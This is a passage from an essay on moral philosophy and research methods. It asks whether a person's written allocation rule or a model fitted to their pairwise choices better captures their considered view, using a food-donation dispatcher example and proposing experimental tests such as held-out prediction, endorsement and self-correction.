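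A simple version of this argument would favour the dispatcher's rule because the rule came from reasoning and the choices were quick reactions. R2, the pantry director who trusted his principles more than his answers, would probably agree. But Singer's evidence concerns physical harm, and the dispatcher isn't face to face with A or B. Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is more relevant. It argues that distance doesn't in itself weaken our duty to help, although we may have reason to help people nearby first if we can help them more effectively.

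The dispatcher's reason for picking A therefore matters. If A just seems more familiar, Singer would disregard the choice. But if long trips make volunteers quit, so that the charity delivers less food, Singer would have to count that in A's favour.

Principles can have doubtful origins too. Singer points out that Christianity shaped many people's intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia, and that those intuitions can outlast their faith. The dispatcher may have acquired "the neediest first" in the same way. Singer answers that some principles may have a rational basis, such as Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one individual's good matters no more than another's. But no one can derive 10 points for closeness and 20 for poverty from that axiom, because it implies that clients and drivers count equally but doesn't specify how much good a carload of bread does in each district.

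Singer's argument therefore supports the written rule only if the rule is better reasoned than the choices. Even then, it supports the rule as an answer to what is right rather than what the person believes, because someone who learns that an intuition has a disreputable history may still believe it.

### Should the choices correct the principle?

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *particularism*, argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on having principles. His main reason is that the same fact can count for an action in one case and not in another. If you borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you discover they stole it from a library. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, give a similar example from kidney allocation. Many people think that having five children is a reason to give a patient the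 kidney, but it may not be one if the patient has been convicted of child abuse.

Closeness can likewise count differently from case to case. A pantry next door to a bakery may already collect the bakery's unsold bread, so its closeness can suggest that it needs this donation less. A particularist would say that a dispatcher comparing A and B may notice something that a rule that assigns fixed points leaves out.

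Particularism still doesn't support the comparison model, because the model's fixed weights of 3 and 1 are also a principle, and a cruder one than many people would write. A particularist has reason to trust the dispatcher's judgement about A and B, made with full knowledge of both recipients, but much less reason to trust what an algorithm infers from 50 other pairs.

In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against particularism that people learn words like "right" from examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible if the examples had no pattern in common. Dancy replies that people can learn this skill without being able to state a principle. The kidney studies provide some evidence of patterns, since simple models predicted around 90% of people's held-out choices. But participants saw only a few features of each patient, without most of the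 surrounding facts that could change whether a feature counts for or against someone, so the studies provide little evidence of how closely people's judgements follow patterns in real life.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin also put cases first, but without rejecting principles. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) they defend *casuistry*, an old method of moral reasoning that starts from clear cases and decides harder ones by how closely they resemble them. They were inspired by a 1970s US commission on the ethics of medical research. Jonsen was a commissioner and Toulmin worked for the commission. Its eleven members had very different backgrounds, yet they largely agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable, but disagreed about why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners were surer of their verdicts than of any principle behind them.

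The same may be true of one person. The dispatcher may be more confident that A should get the bread than in any reason for it, and a rule consists entirely of such reasons. But agreement on cases can hide differences that matter later. Two dispatchers might both pick A, one to spare the volunteers and the other because the bread is going stale. The models learned from their comparisons would look alike. If the charity then hired a paid driver, the first dispatcher might switch to B, but the second would not.

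The commission's example also has limits. The commissioners discussed detailed cases for months, while people in comparison studies judge short lists of features one after another. The commissioners also did eventually agree on three broad principles, which the commission published in the Belmont Report.

A casuist would consider the choice between A and B too hard to serve as a starting point. Suppose instead that the dispatcher is certain that food should go to a district with 60% poverty, 30 minutes away, rather than to one with no poverty, 5 minutes away. The written rule selects the poor district. The learned weights select the other, because they treat 25 minutes of travel as equivalent to 75 percentage points of poverty. Starting from this clear case, a casuist would favour the written rule over the model, even though the model was fitted to cases.

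### Adjusting each to the other

The method of *reflective equilibrium* allows us to revise either our principles or our judgments about cases when they conflict. Nelson Goodman described it in 1955 in a discussion of logic, though the encyclopedia entry *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that he didn't use that name. Goodman thought that we justify particular inferences by showing that they follow valid rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept. On this view, we change a rule if it permits an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. This is circular, but Goodman calls the circle "a virtuous one" in a passage quoted in the entry *Goodman, Nelson (1906–1998)*.

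John Rawls had already proposed something similar for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), and he named the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He first sets out which judgements about cases should count. The person judging must have nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one. Competent people must tend to judge similar cases the same way at different times. Finally, the person must not have reached the verdict by deliberately applying a principle, because the verdict would then not be an independent test of that principle.

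Few answers in a comparison study meet these conditions. The cases are hypothetical, nobody hears from the pantries, and people have to choose even when they are unsure. Under the model of our dispatcher, B has a 38% chance of being picked over A, so a choice of A is far from certain. The last condition also affects the food project. If participants answered the second round of comparisons by applying the rule they had just written, those answers can't count as evidence for it.

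Rawls also argues that a principle should reproduce people's considered judgements, win the agreement of competent people after open discussion, and resolve cases that have puzzled them. It should also be able to prevail over some judgements, so that people who notice a conflict sometimes feel that the judgement was mistaken. Ideally they can also find the cause of the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias.

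Some of the principles Rawls tentatively suggests apply directly to food. They rank competing claims by need, which favours B. But if satisfying a claim affects other people's interests, those have to be weighed too, and they would include the volunteers' time.

In 1979 Norman Daniels described a *wide* form of the method, which also takes background theories and arguments into account. For one person, the full procedure looks roughly like this:

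1. Collect the person's judgements about cases, and set aside any that they made in haste, without conviction or with a stake in the outcome.
2. Look for principles that would produce the remaining judgements.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, change whichever seems less credible when the person considers them together.
4. Bring in relevant facts, rival principles and theories about matters such as what a charity is for, and see whether they change anything.
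5. Repeat until nothing needs changing.

Without the fourth step, the result is a *narrow* equilibrium. It makes the person's existing views consistent but doesn't confront them with serious alternatives.

Our dispatcher might think again about A and B and realise that they picked A because they imagined a volunteer complaining about the drive. Then they learn that many volunteers care about need as much as travel time, and they change their choice to B. But they also notice that the written rule would send a volunteer to a pantry 55 minutes away instead of one 5 minutes away if the district's poverty rate were 46% instead of 20%. That still seems wrong to them, so they limit the drive to 45 minutes. The resulting rule selects B but differs from both original models.

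A colleague with the same conflict may resolve it differently. If they remember two drivers who quit after a series of long trips, they may stand by their choice of A and raise the maximum for closeness from 10 points to 32. A then wins by 31.7 to 31, so this colleague's rule and choice also agree. Better information about why drivers quit might lead the two dispatchers to agree, but they could also agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much a volunteer's evening matters.

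Some philosophers therefore doubt that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that it only reshuffles our prejudices. For example, someone who favours pantries run by their own church might adopt the principle that charities should support trusted partners. Their principle and choices would then be consistent. Daniels hoped that the wide method would expose such cases, because the background theories need some support independent of the judgements they help to test.

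Singer doesn't object to a wide reflective equilibrium that lets people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he considers it "close to vacuous", since almost any way of doing ethics would then count. Sandberg (2011) defends the method against Singer, partly by examining how Singer argues in *Practical Ethics*. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to justify them by some appeal to human judgement. We still have to decide which judgements to trust.

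These objections are much weaker if we only want to know what the dispatcher believes. Singer argues that reflective equilibrium wrongly treats moral judgements as data, like observations in science, although a moral theory isn't meant to explain why we think as we do. But a model of someone's view is meant to fit what that person thinks. Rawls compared describing a person's sense of justice to describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. A linguist can describe a language without showing that it is a good one, and a model can likewise count a consistent prejudice as part of the person's view even though the prejudice may be wrong.

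Reflective equilibrium therefore gives us a reason to give the dispatcher a chance to revise both models before we choose between them. Experimenters have given people similar chances to reconsider inconsistent answers. The food project did so only in part, since participants couldn't return to their rules after the second round.

### Was there a view before anyone asked?

Perhaps the dispatcher had no view about how to trade minutes against poverty until somebody asked. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), thinks that people often build their preferences while answering, especially when the question is complex and unfamiliar. He compares this to a joke in which one baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," while two others say they call pitches as they see them and as they are.

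The main evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, one gamble offered an 11-in-12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1-in-12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10-in-12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when people had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, they asked more for the one with the bigger prize 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer gamble, 87% put a higher price on the other.

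Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money. Several economists tried and failed to eliminate the reversals with stronger incentives and better instructions. The reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have had consistent preferences all along, or they may only have learned to be consistent because of the penalties.

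If the dispatcher constructs the exchange rate in this way, each model records a view formed during a particular task rather than an earlier belief about A and B. We can still ask which task was a better way to form a view. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who design surveys about environmental values should see themselves as architects instead of archaeologists. They recommend considering the aspects of a problem separately and then combining them systematically, which is closer to writing a rule than to choosing between pairs. But Slovic also says that quite different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through, so there may be more than one acceptable result.

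On this view, whoever designs the task is partly responsible for the answer. Douglas MacLean argues that doctors who explain treatments help to construct their patients' preferences, so they should do it consciously and without dominating the patient. Researchers do something similar when they choose the features, their ranges and the order of the questions.

But not every value is constructed on the spot. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper about the human ratings used to train language models, places answers on a spectrum from no opinion to a genuine preference. A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit their related attitudes. Many views about allocation are genuine by the first criterion. People choosing between kidney patients gave the same answer to easy cases at least 99% of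 the time.

The dispatcher's two models also agree in many cases. An extra minute of driving offsets half a percentage point of poverty in one model and three points in the other. Both models therefore choose the more distant recipient if that recipient's district is more than three points poorer per extra minute, and the nearer recipient if it is less than half a point poorer per extra minute. B's district is 30 points poorer and 20 minutes further away, which is 1.5 points per minute, so the models disagree.

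It is plausible that the dispatcher firmly believes need and travel time both matter, and has a settled view of lopsided cases, but has no precise view of how to trade one off against the other. If so, there is a fact about which recipient the dispatcher favours in many cases, but not in the case of A and B. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that people can understand the same word differently. So a dispatcher who means "hunger" by "need" when writing the rule, but sees only a poverty rate in the comparisons, may have a stable view that one of the models misrepresents.

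### What would the person think if they knew more?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. to choose who would receive a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. A model that reproduced this choice would also reproduce the effects of tiredness and favouritism. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would rather predict what the surgeon would say if informed, rational and impartial.

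Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take part of the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar as confirmation. For kidney allocation, they propose giving people different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. If new information changes a person's choice, and the person agrees that it was relevant, the later choice is closer to their real values.

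The charity could try this test with our dispatcher by showing them what volunteers say about long trips, then asking about A and B again. If the dispatcher switches to B and agrees that the information matters, the old comparison model was based partly on a mistake. If they still pick A, we can at least rule out that mistake.

Confusion is harder to correct for. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest describing the same patients by three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature a lot of weight only when there are nine may be overwhelmed. But they may also have a good reason to weigh it differently given the other facts, as a particularist would expect, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that the two explanations may be hard to tell apart.

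They also think that people are better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count. If so, we should rely on the dispatcher's rule for which features to include, and on the dispatcher's choices for how much weight each gets. But many people in the studies of choosing homes and films reported their weights quite accurately, so it is less certain that we should rely on choices for the weights.

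Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg regard the corrected judgement only as evidence about what is truly right, and they want the surgeon to make the final decision. The surgeon can be more confident if the model's output matches their own judgement, and has a reason to stop and think or ask a colleague if it doesn't.

The most serious worry is who decides what counts as a bias. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer that people should be held to their own standards. Nearly everyone agrees that ignorance and prejudice distort moral judgements, and most participants in their surveys said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect who gets a kidney. But the participants disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependents. If researchers use a majority's list of biases to correct one person's view, they will sometimes replace that view with the majority's. The researchers also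 edit the list of features, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that this can introduce the researchers' own biases.

Even a person's own standards may not settle which view is real. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg warn that geographic information can bring race and wealth back into a decision, because it is correlated with both. Our dispatcher may sincerely think that a district's wealth should never count in its favour. But a large weight on closeness sends more food to wealthier districts, because many donors are there. The suggested check is to compare how often different groups receive the good when other features are equal. If travel time is one of those features, the check will show no advantage for wealthier districts. If travel time is left out, the check will show an advantage, and correcting it will also remove some of the dispatcher's concern for the drivers. Someone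 therefore has to decide whether closeness is a legitimate reason or a source of bias. Asking the dispatcher doesn't resolve this, because they gave closeness a small weight in their rule and a large one in their choices.

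## How can one test which model represents a person better?

The dispatcher can't settle which of the two models is their real view just by saying so, but researchers can gather evidence in three ways. They can check which model better predicts the dispatcher's new choices, ask which one the dispatcher endorses, or show the dispatcher where the rule and the choices conflict and see which one they revise. Any of these tests can favour the wrong model if the researchers choose the cases or the order badly.

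### Predicting new choices

Held-out accuracy is the most common test, and stated weights have done surprisingly well on it. In 1982 Paul Schoemaker and Carter Waid had students judge college applicants and compared several ways of finding the students' weights, including regression on their judgements, the analytic hierarchy process and dividing points among the criteria. The methods gave different weights but predicted about equally well. In 1997 V. Srinivasan and Chan Su Park asked business students to rate the features of jobs and the importance of each feature. These ratings predicted which jobs the students chose about as well as a more elaborate method that also used their evaluations of whole job descriptions.

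The result for college applicants means that accuracy may not show which model's weights are right. Of our dispatcher's two models, one favours poverty two to one and the other favours closeness three to one. If travel times and poverty rates are spread evenly and vary independently, one recipient is ahead on both features in half of all random pairs, so both models select it. In the other half, the models agree about half the time. These two very different models therefore disagree on only about a quarter of random pairs.

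The job study is more persuasive than most because it tested the ratings on real decisions. The food project's test, by contrast, used the same format as the comparison models' training, which can bias the result. Suppose, for example, that the dispatcher's considered view is exactly the written rule, but seeing recipients in pairs always makes the dispatcher think of the drivers and answer as the learned model would. The learned model then scores 100% and the rule 75%, even though the rule is right by assumption, and asking more questions would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

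A fairer test would use a format that neither model was built from, such as asking the dispatcher to divide ten carloads of food among six pantries. Real decisions are a less useful standard here than in the job study, because a model could predict the dispatchers' decisions well by learning the habits that the charity wanted to change.

Small tests are also noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its score on 50 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057, or about 6 percentage points. The model could easily score anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

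Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because we can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. Only the others can separate the models. For R2, the pantry director who kept his rule, the comparison model predicted 45 of 50 answers and the rule 38. The comparison model's lead of seven could have come about in several ways. A *sign test* treats each question that only one model got right as a coin toss and gives the probability, p, of a split at least that uneven:

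| Only the comparison model right | Only the rule right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.14 |

All four rows fit R2's totals. By the usual standard of 0.05, only the first two would be evidence that the comparison model predicts him better. The accuracy table in the food study gives only totals, so we can't tell which row is his. Anyone who compares models this way should publish the results for each question.

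### How well could a perfect model do?

Even a perfect model of someone's considered view can't predict their slips. Suppose the dispatcher gives their considered answer with probability q every time, and slips occur independently. If we ask the same question twice, the two answers match when both are considered or both are slips. The probability of a match is

r = q² + (1 − q)²

which we can solve for q:

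q = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If the dispatcher repeats their own answer 85% of the time, q is 0.92, so a perfect model would predict about 92% of their answers. A model that scores 90% is close to the best possible, while one that scores 80% could improve by about 12 points.

Boerstler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of people changed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. At these rates, the ceiling would be between 96% and 89% if everyone were equally prone to slips. The stability of 86% to 88% on hard kidney cases is the share of answers that matched the person's usual one, so it is already a rough estimate of the ceiling and doesn't belong in the formula.

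Slips also make good and bad models look more alike. When q is 0.92, a model that matches the considered view in 95% of cases scores about 88%, and one that matches it in 85% of cases scores about 79%. The gap shrinks from ten points to less than nine, so researchers need more questions to detect it.

The formula doesn't account for errors that recur. If pairs of recipients always make the dispatcher think of drivers, the dispatcher's first and second answers will shift in the same direction and still match. The estimated ceiling will be high, and a model can get close to it by learning the error, because the ceiling measures how consistent the answers are rather than how well they express what the person thinks.

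### Asking which model the person endorses

Asking people which model they endorse lets them reject one that predicts their choices well, as R2 did. But smooth lines and recency may have swayed some participants in the food project, and explaining one model better than the other could also sway people. Pride in having written the rules probably didn't bias participants much towards them, since Lee and colleagues noticed no difference in how responsible people felt for the two models.

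The other problems are fairly easy to reduce. Researchers can draw both models in the same style, show them in random order, and ask the participant to choose before revealing any accuracy scores. They can also add another person's model that fits the participant's answers reasonably well and looks just as plausible. If the participant endorses that model as readily as their own two, their endorsement is weak evidence that a model represents them.

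It also helps to ask the person twice which model represents them better, once with graphs of the weights and once with lists of who would have received the last month's donations under each model. Someone who picks the rule from the graphs but the comparison model from the lists may like the rule's principles without accepting their consequences.

### Letting people correct themselves

A more demanding test is to show people where their rules and choices conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The rules were six *axioms* of decision theory, or basic principles of consistent choice.

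Participants first saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They then decided whether to have the axiom determine their choice or to make it themselves. This decision could affect their pay, so it was risky to endorse an axiom they didn't believe in. The experiment also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", to check whether people would accept any rule they were given. People accepted about 85% of the axioms and about 10% of their opposites.

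Participants then made choices in 33 lottery problems, many of which earlier researchers had used to provoke violations of the axioms. People who had endorsed an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Sincerely wanting to follow a rule evidently didn't make people follow it. Someone may therefore still believe in a rule that predicts their choices badly.

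Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with a neutral explanation of how their choices would have differed under the axiom. They could change their lottery choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing. The table shows what they did as percentages of the conflicts, leaving out the few percent in which they did both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
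|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way every time | 52 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| If you pick an option from three, also pick it from two of them | 63 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| If you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 41 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both changes nothing | 22 | 55 | 0 | 41 |
| Mixing the same third lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
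| Prefer a lottery that gives better chances of reaching every prize level | 194 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47 | 13 | 37 |
| Their opposites | 124 | 20 | 35 | 33 |

When people restored consistency by changing only their rules or only their choices, they changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck call the original choices mistakes because people knew more when they revised them.

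People left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, perhaps partly because they were tired. They left 31% unresolved at the first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at the last, though this increase could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. An unresolved conflict may therefore mean that the person stands by both the rule and the choice, or only that they had had enough of the task.

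Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had found much more resistance in 1974. Their 29 participants made hypothetical choices between lotteries and then read an argument against their choices. Those who had violated the principle that shared outcomes shouldn't matter read a defence of it, and the rest read a defence of violating it. Few changed their minds. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), later experiments with real payments support that result.

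The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Slovic and Tversky tested a version of the axiom about mixing in a third lottery, and people in the later experiment also changed their choices in only about a third of the conflicts with that axiom. The later experiment's high overall figure comes mostly from other axioms. The source of the advice may also matter, since Slovic and Tversky's participants read an argument from the experimenters, while the later participants faced a rule they had accepted themselves.

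Researchers can also point out a conflict without mentioning a rule. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked people about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them which of their choices were inconsistent, and let them reconsider. This puts less pressure on people to obey a principle, but it doesn't show whether they would endorse the principle if they saw it.

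### When is a revision a correction?

People may change a choice that conflicts with a rule because they see that the choice was wrong, or because they assume that a rule on a screen must be right. A second experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, with 500 people online, gives some reason to suspect the latter. It tested only the axiom about mixing in a third lottery. When people had accepted the axiom but made choices that conflicted with it, they changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the axiom 24% of the time. When they had accepted the opposite rule, they changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 22% of the time.

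Participants also took a test of reflective thinking. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. This pattern would make sense if some people were deferring to the axiom rather than recognising a mistake. But one participant who switched explained that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". This is a better reason than deference, because the participant was using the axiom to settle hard cases.

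In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original laboratory data, taking into account that each person gave several answers. People were clearly more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases, the axiom about picking from three options and the one about A, B and C. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for picking from three options, but the effect was smaller. The researchers suspect that violations of the other axioms are harder to recognise because several of those axioms involve combined lotteries.

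Herweg and colleagues changed the design itself. They left out the absurd opposites, which might have made the ordinary axioms look good by comparison. They let people revise all their choices, including those that didn't conflict with anything, and showed all the choices relevant to an axiom together. They also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. One pair looked like this:

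| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 62% chance of winning at least €9 and the second only 58%. The first is therefore better according to the last axiom in the earlier table. But someone who picks the first has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might deliberately pick the second. In a 1992 experiment with the same probabilities and prizes a third as large, 42% of 90 people picked the second lottery.

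Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person ended up following and endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept violating it and ended up not endorsing it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional. Whether people correct their choices or stand by them may therefore depend on whether the experiment shows the reasons for breaking a rule as clearly as the rule itself.

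### How much of this applies to food and kidneys?

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study people's attitudes to fairness rules. Some conflicts would closely resemble those in their experiment. A dispatcher who picks pantry C over D, D over E, and E over C breaks the same axiom as someone who does this with lotteries, and might well want to correct one of the choices.

When a choice of recipient A conflicts with "10 points for closeness, 20 for poverty", the rule has much less authority than an axiom, because someone can reject those points without being inconsistent. The dispatcher can also amend the rule, for instance by giving closeness more points, whereas people in the lottery experiments could only keep an axiom or drop it. A single amendment may settle a dozen conflicts, while changing a choice settles only one. Researchers should therefore count the conflicts that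 each kind of change settles, not the number of changes.

The incentives differ too. Lottery players lose their own money if they answer carelessly, but nobody can pay a dispatcher for the right answer about A and B, because nobody knows what it is. Researchers could make the answers matter by sending a real donation to the recipient chosen in one randomly selected question. This would discourage careless answers, but not answers given to look good. Dropping "the neediest first" in front of a researcher might be more embarrassing than dropping an axiom about lotteries, so it would be better to let people revise their answers in private.

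The lottery experiments are therefore a good model for the method, but they give no reason to expect that people would side with their allocation rules 79% of the time. The main lesson for the design is to present both sides equally well. If the screen shows that B's clients are poorer, it should also show how a long trip burdens the driver.

### Using the cases on which the models disagree

Random questions waste most of the dispatcher's time, because the two models agree on three quarters of them. If one model is right about two thirds of the disagreements, researchers need about 70 disagreements to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Finding that many would take about 280 random questions, but a computer can select 70 pairs in advance on which the models disagree.

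When the two models disagree, exactly one is right, so a higher score for one on these cases means a lower score for the other. The model with the higher score may still be poor, since both can be wrong on cases where they agree. The test should also include some of those cases.

The selection of cases can determine which model appears better. Suppose the dispatcher's considered weight for closeness is 0.5, between the rule's 0.33 and the learned model's 0.75. A and B tie at a weight of 0.6, so the dispatcher favours B, as the rule predicts. In a pair that ties at 0.4, the dispatcher favours the nearer recipient, as the learned model predicts. A researcher who uses mostly pairs like A and B will conclude that the rule represents the dispatcher better, and one who uses mostly pairs that tie at 0.4 will conclude the opposite, though neither model is accurate. To avoid this, researchers should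 draw the disagreements from donations that the charity handles, and report the tie point at which the person's choices switch from matching one model to matching the other.

A simple count also gives trivial and serious errors the same weight. If the rule and the learned model disagree on ten decisions, the rule might be right about six where the dispatcher rates the harm of choosing the wrong recipient at 1 out of 10. The learned model would then be right about the other four, where the dispatcher might rate the harm at 5. The rule wins the count by six to four, but its errors add up to 20 points of harm and the learned model's to only 6.

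These ratings should come from the dispatcher rather than from the models' score gaps. Between A and B, the gap is 22% of the maximum score under the rule and 12.5% under the learned model. Using either figure would make the weight of each comparison depend on one of the models being tested.

### A protocol that combines the tests

A study could run all these tests on the same people in four sessions, each about a week apart, with a short follow-up:

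1. **Build both models.** Randomly assign half the participants to write a rule and then answer 60 comparisons, and the other half to do the reverse. Use the same features, ranges and question ("Who ought to receive the food?") in both tasks.
2. **Revise them in the opposite order.** Let everyone change their rule and answer another 60 comparisons. Those who started with the rule now finish with it. Then freeze both models.
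3. **Test the predictions.** Select 40 realistic cases on which the two models disagree and 20 on which they agree, and mix them. Let people say that they are undecided, and ask how bad it would be if the other recipient got the food. Also have them divide ten carloads among six pantries, a format that neither model was built from.
4. **Measure steadiness, then endorsement, then revision.** Repeat the 40 disagreements to estimate the ceiling. Next, show the two models and a stranger's model in the same style and in random order, and ask which represents the person best. Only then reveal about 15 conflicts between the person's own rule and choices, with the best reason for each side. Let people change the choice, amend the rule or leave both. Add a few conflicts with the stranger's rule, labelled as such, to see how readily people give way to any rule.
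5. **Check whether the changes last.** Two weeks later, ask about new cases on which the original rule, the amended rule and the comparison model don't all agree.

The prediction tests come before anyone sees the models because seeing them could change people's answers. Endorsement comes before revision for the same reason.

Researchers should also decide in advance what result would show that one model is better. If a participant answers all 40 disagreements, a model has to predict at least 27 of the answers correctly for p to fall below 0.05. If the participant gives the same answer to 30 of the 40 a week later, even a perfect model would be expected to predict only about 85% of the original answers, or 34, correctly.

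Randomizing the order can't remove its effect from one person's result, but it makes it possible to measure the effect across the group. If nearly everyone endorses the model they worked on last, one dispatcher's endorsement is weak evidence of which model is better.

The follow-up helps when the tests disagree. Suppose the comparison model predicts 30 of the dispatcher's 40 choices, but the dispatcher changes most of the conflicting choices to fit the rule. If their new choices two weeks later also follow the rule, the rule is probably closer to their considered view. If they go back to favouring the nearer recipient, they may only have been deferring to the rule while it was on the screen.

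## Can rules and comparisons be combined in one model?

The easiest way to combine a person's two models is to average them. Our dispatcher's written rule gives closeness a weight of 0.33, and the model learned from their choices gives it 0.75. The average is 0.54, which is below the 0.6 at which recipients A and B tie, so B gets the food. But we could also average the exchange rates. One minute of driving offsets half a percentage point of poverty in the rule and three points in the learned model, or 1.75 points on average. A's 20-minute advantage is then worth 35 points, and B's district is only 30 points poorer, so A gets the food. Averaging always produces an answer, but that answer depends on an arbitrary choice of what to average, and the rule and the learned model still disagree.

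Better methods use the rule and the choices for different jobs, or use each to question the other.

### Going back and forth between cases and rules

The most direct method is to alternate between choices and rules. The person makes some choices, writes a rule, checks where they conflict, revises either the rule or the choices, and then chooses between new pairs. They stop when new cases no longer give them a reason to change anything. The food project did part of this.

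*PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a website that helps with the hardest step, finding the conflicts. It is for groups that write policies together, such as students deciding how their course should regulate the use of generative AI. For each concrete case, users record separately whether the policy as written would allow it and whether they think it should be allowed. If the majority's vote differs from what the policy allows, the website suggests editing the policy. If the policy is ambiguous, the website suggests clarifying it. It makes no suggestion if most people are unsure about the case, because they need to discuss it before they can use it to improve a policy. After every edit, users recheck the policy's other cases, since a change that fixes one can break another.

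In one of the courses, a draft policy let students brainstorm with AI only if the ideas ultimately came from the students. Someone added a case that this wording would forbid but most of the group wanted to allow. The site flagged the mismatch, another student rewrote the policy, and after more changes it won majority support.

Kuo and colleagues tested the site for three days in two courses. They randomly assigned half of each class to a version without the tools for handling cases. The table shows how many policies had a clear majority in the final vote, meaning that votes in favour exceeded votes against by more than half the group's size.

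| | With cases | Without cases |
|---|---|---|
| First course | 14 of 19 policies | 7 of 31 policies |
| Second course | 8 of 11 policies | 7 of 19 policies |

In the second course, the two groups produced almost the same number of popular policies, and the group without cases just made more proposals that failed. Each course had only one group of each kind, so a few persuasive students could have affected the result. Outside raters didn't find either set of policies significantly better. The evidence that working through cases helps people write rules they can support is encouraging but limited, and it comes from groups rather than individuals.

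One person could keep the same kind of record. Our dispatcher would record that the rule sends the food to B but that they would send it to A, and the system would flag the mismatch. But the yellow messages only suggest changing the policy, which makes sense only if the votes are right. R2, the pantry director who trusted his principles more than his answers, would also want a message that questions the vote.

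Alternation can resolve a conflict between a rule and a choice because the person sees the conflict and decides what to change. But in the lottery experiments, people who saw such conflicts left more than a third of them as they were. If the dispatcher stands by both the rule and the choice of A, an accurate model would mark cases like this one as undecided.

### Stating the structure and learning the numbers

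In another approach, the person decides which features count, in which direction, and which ones are forbidden, and their choices determine the weights. This suits people who know what matters to them but can't say how much. If the dispatcher thinks a pantry's religious affiliation should play no part, the researcher leaves it out of the pairs. If they want no trips over 45 minutes, the researcher removes recipients beyond that limit and asks about the rest.

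When the rule and the choices conflict over whether a factor should count, this method follows the rule. That is reasonable if the person has thought about the question. But the stated structure can also hide a conflict about weights. Suppose the dispatcher insists that poverty must count at least as much as closeness. The eight invented choices from earlier fit best with weights of 3.3 for closeness and 1.1 for poverty, which violate this condition. The best-fitting weights that satisfy it are 1.36 for each, and with equal weights B gets the food.

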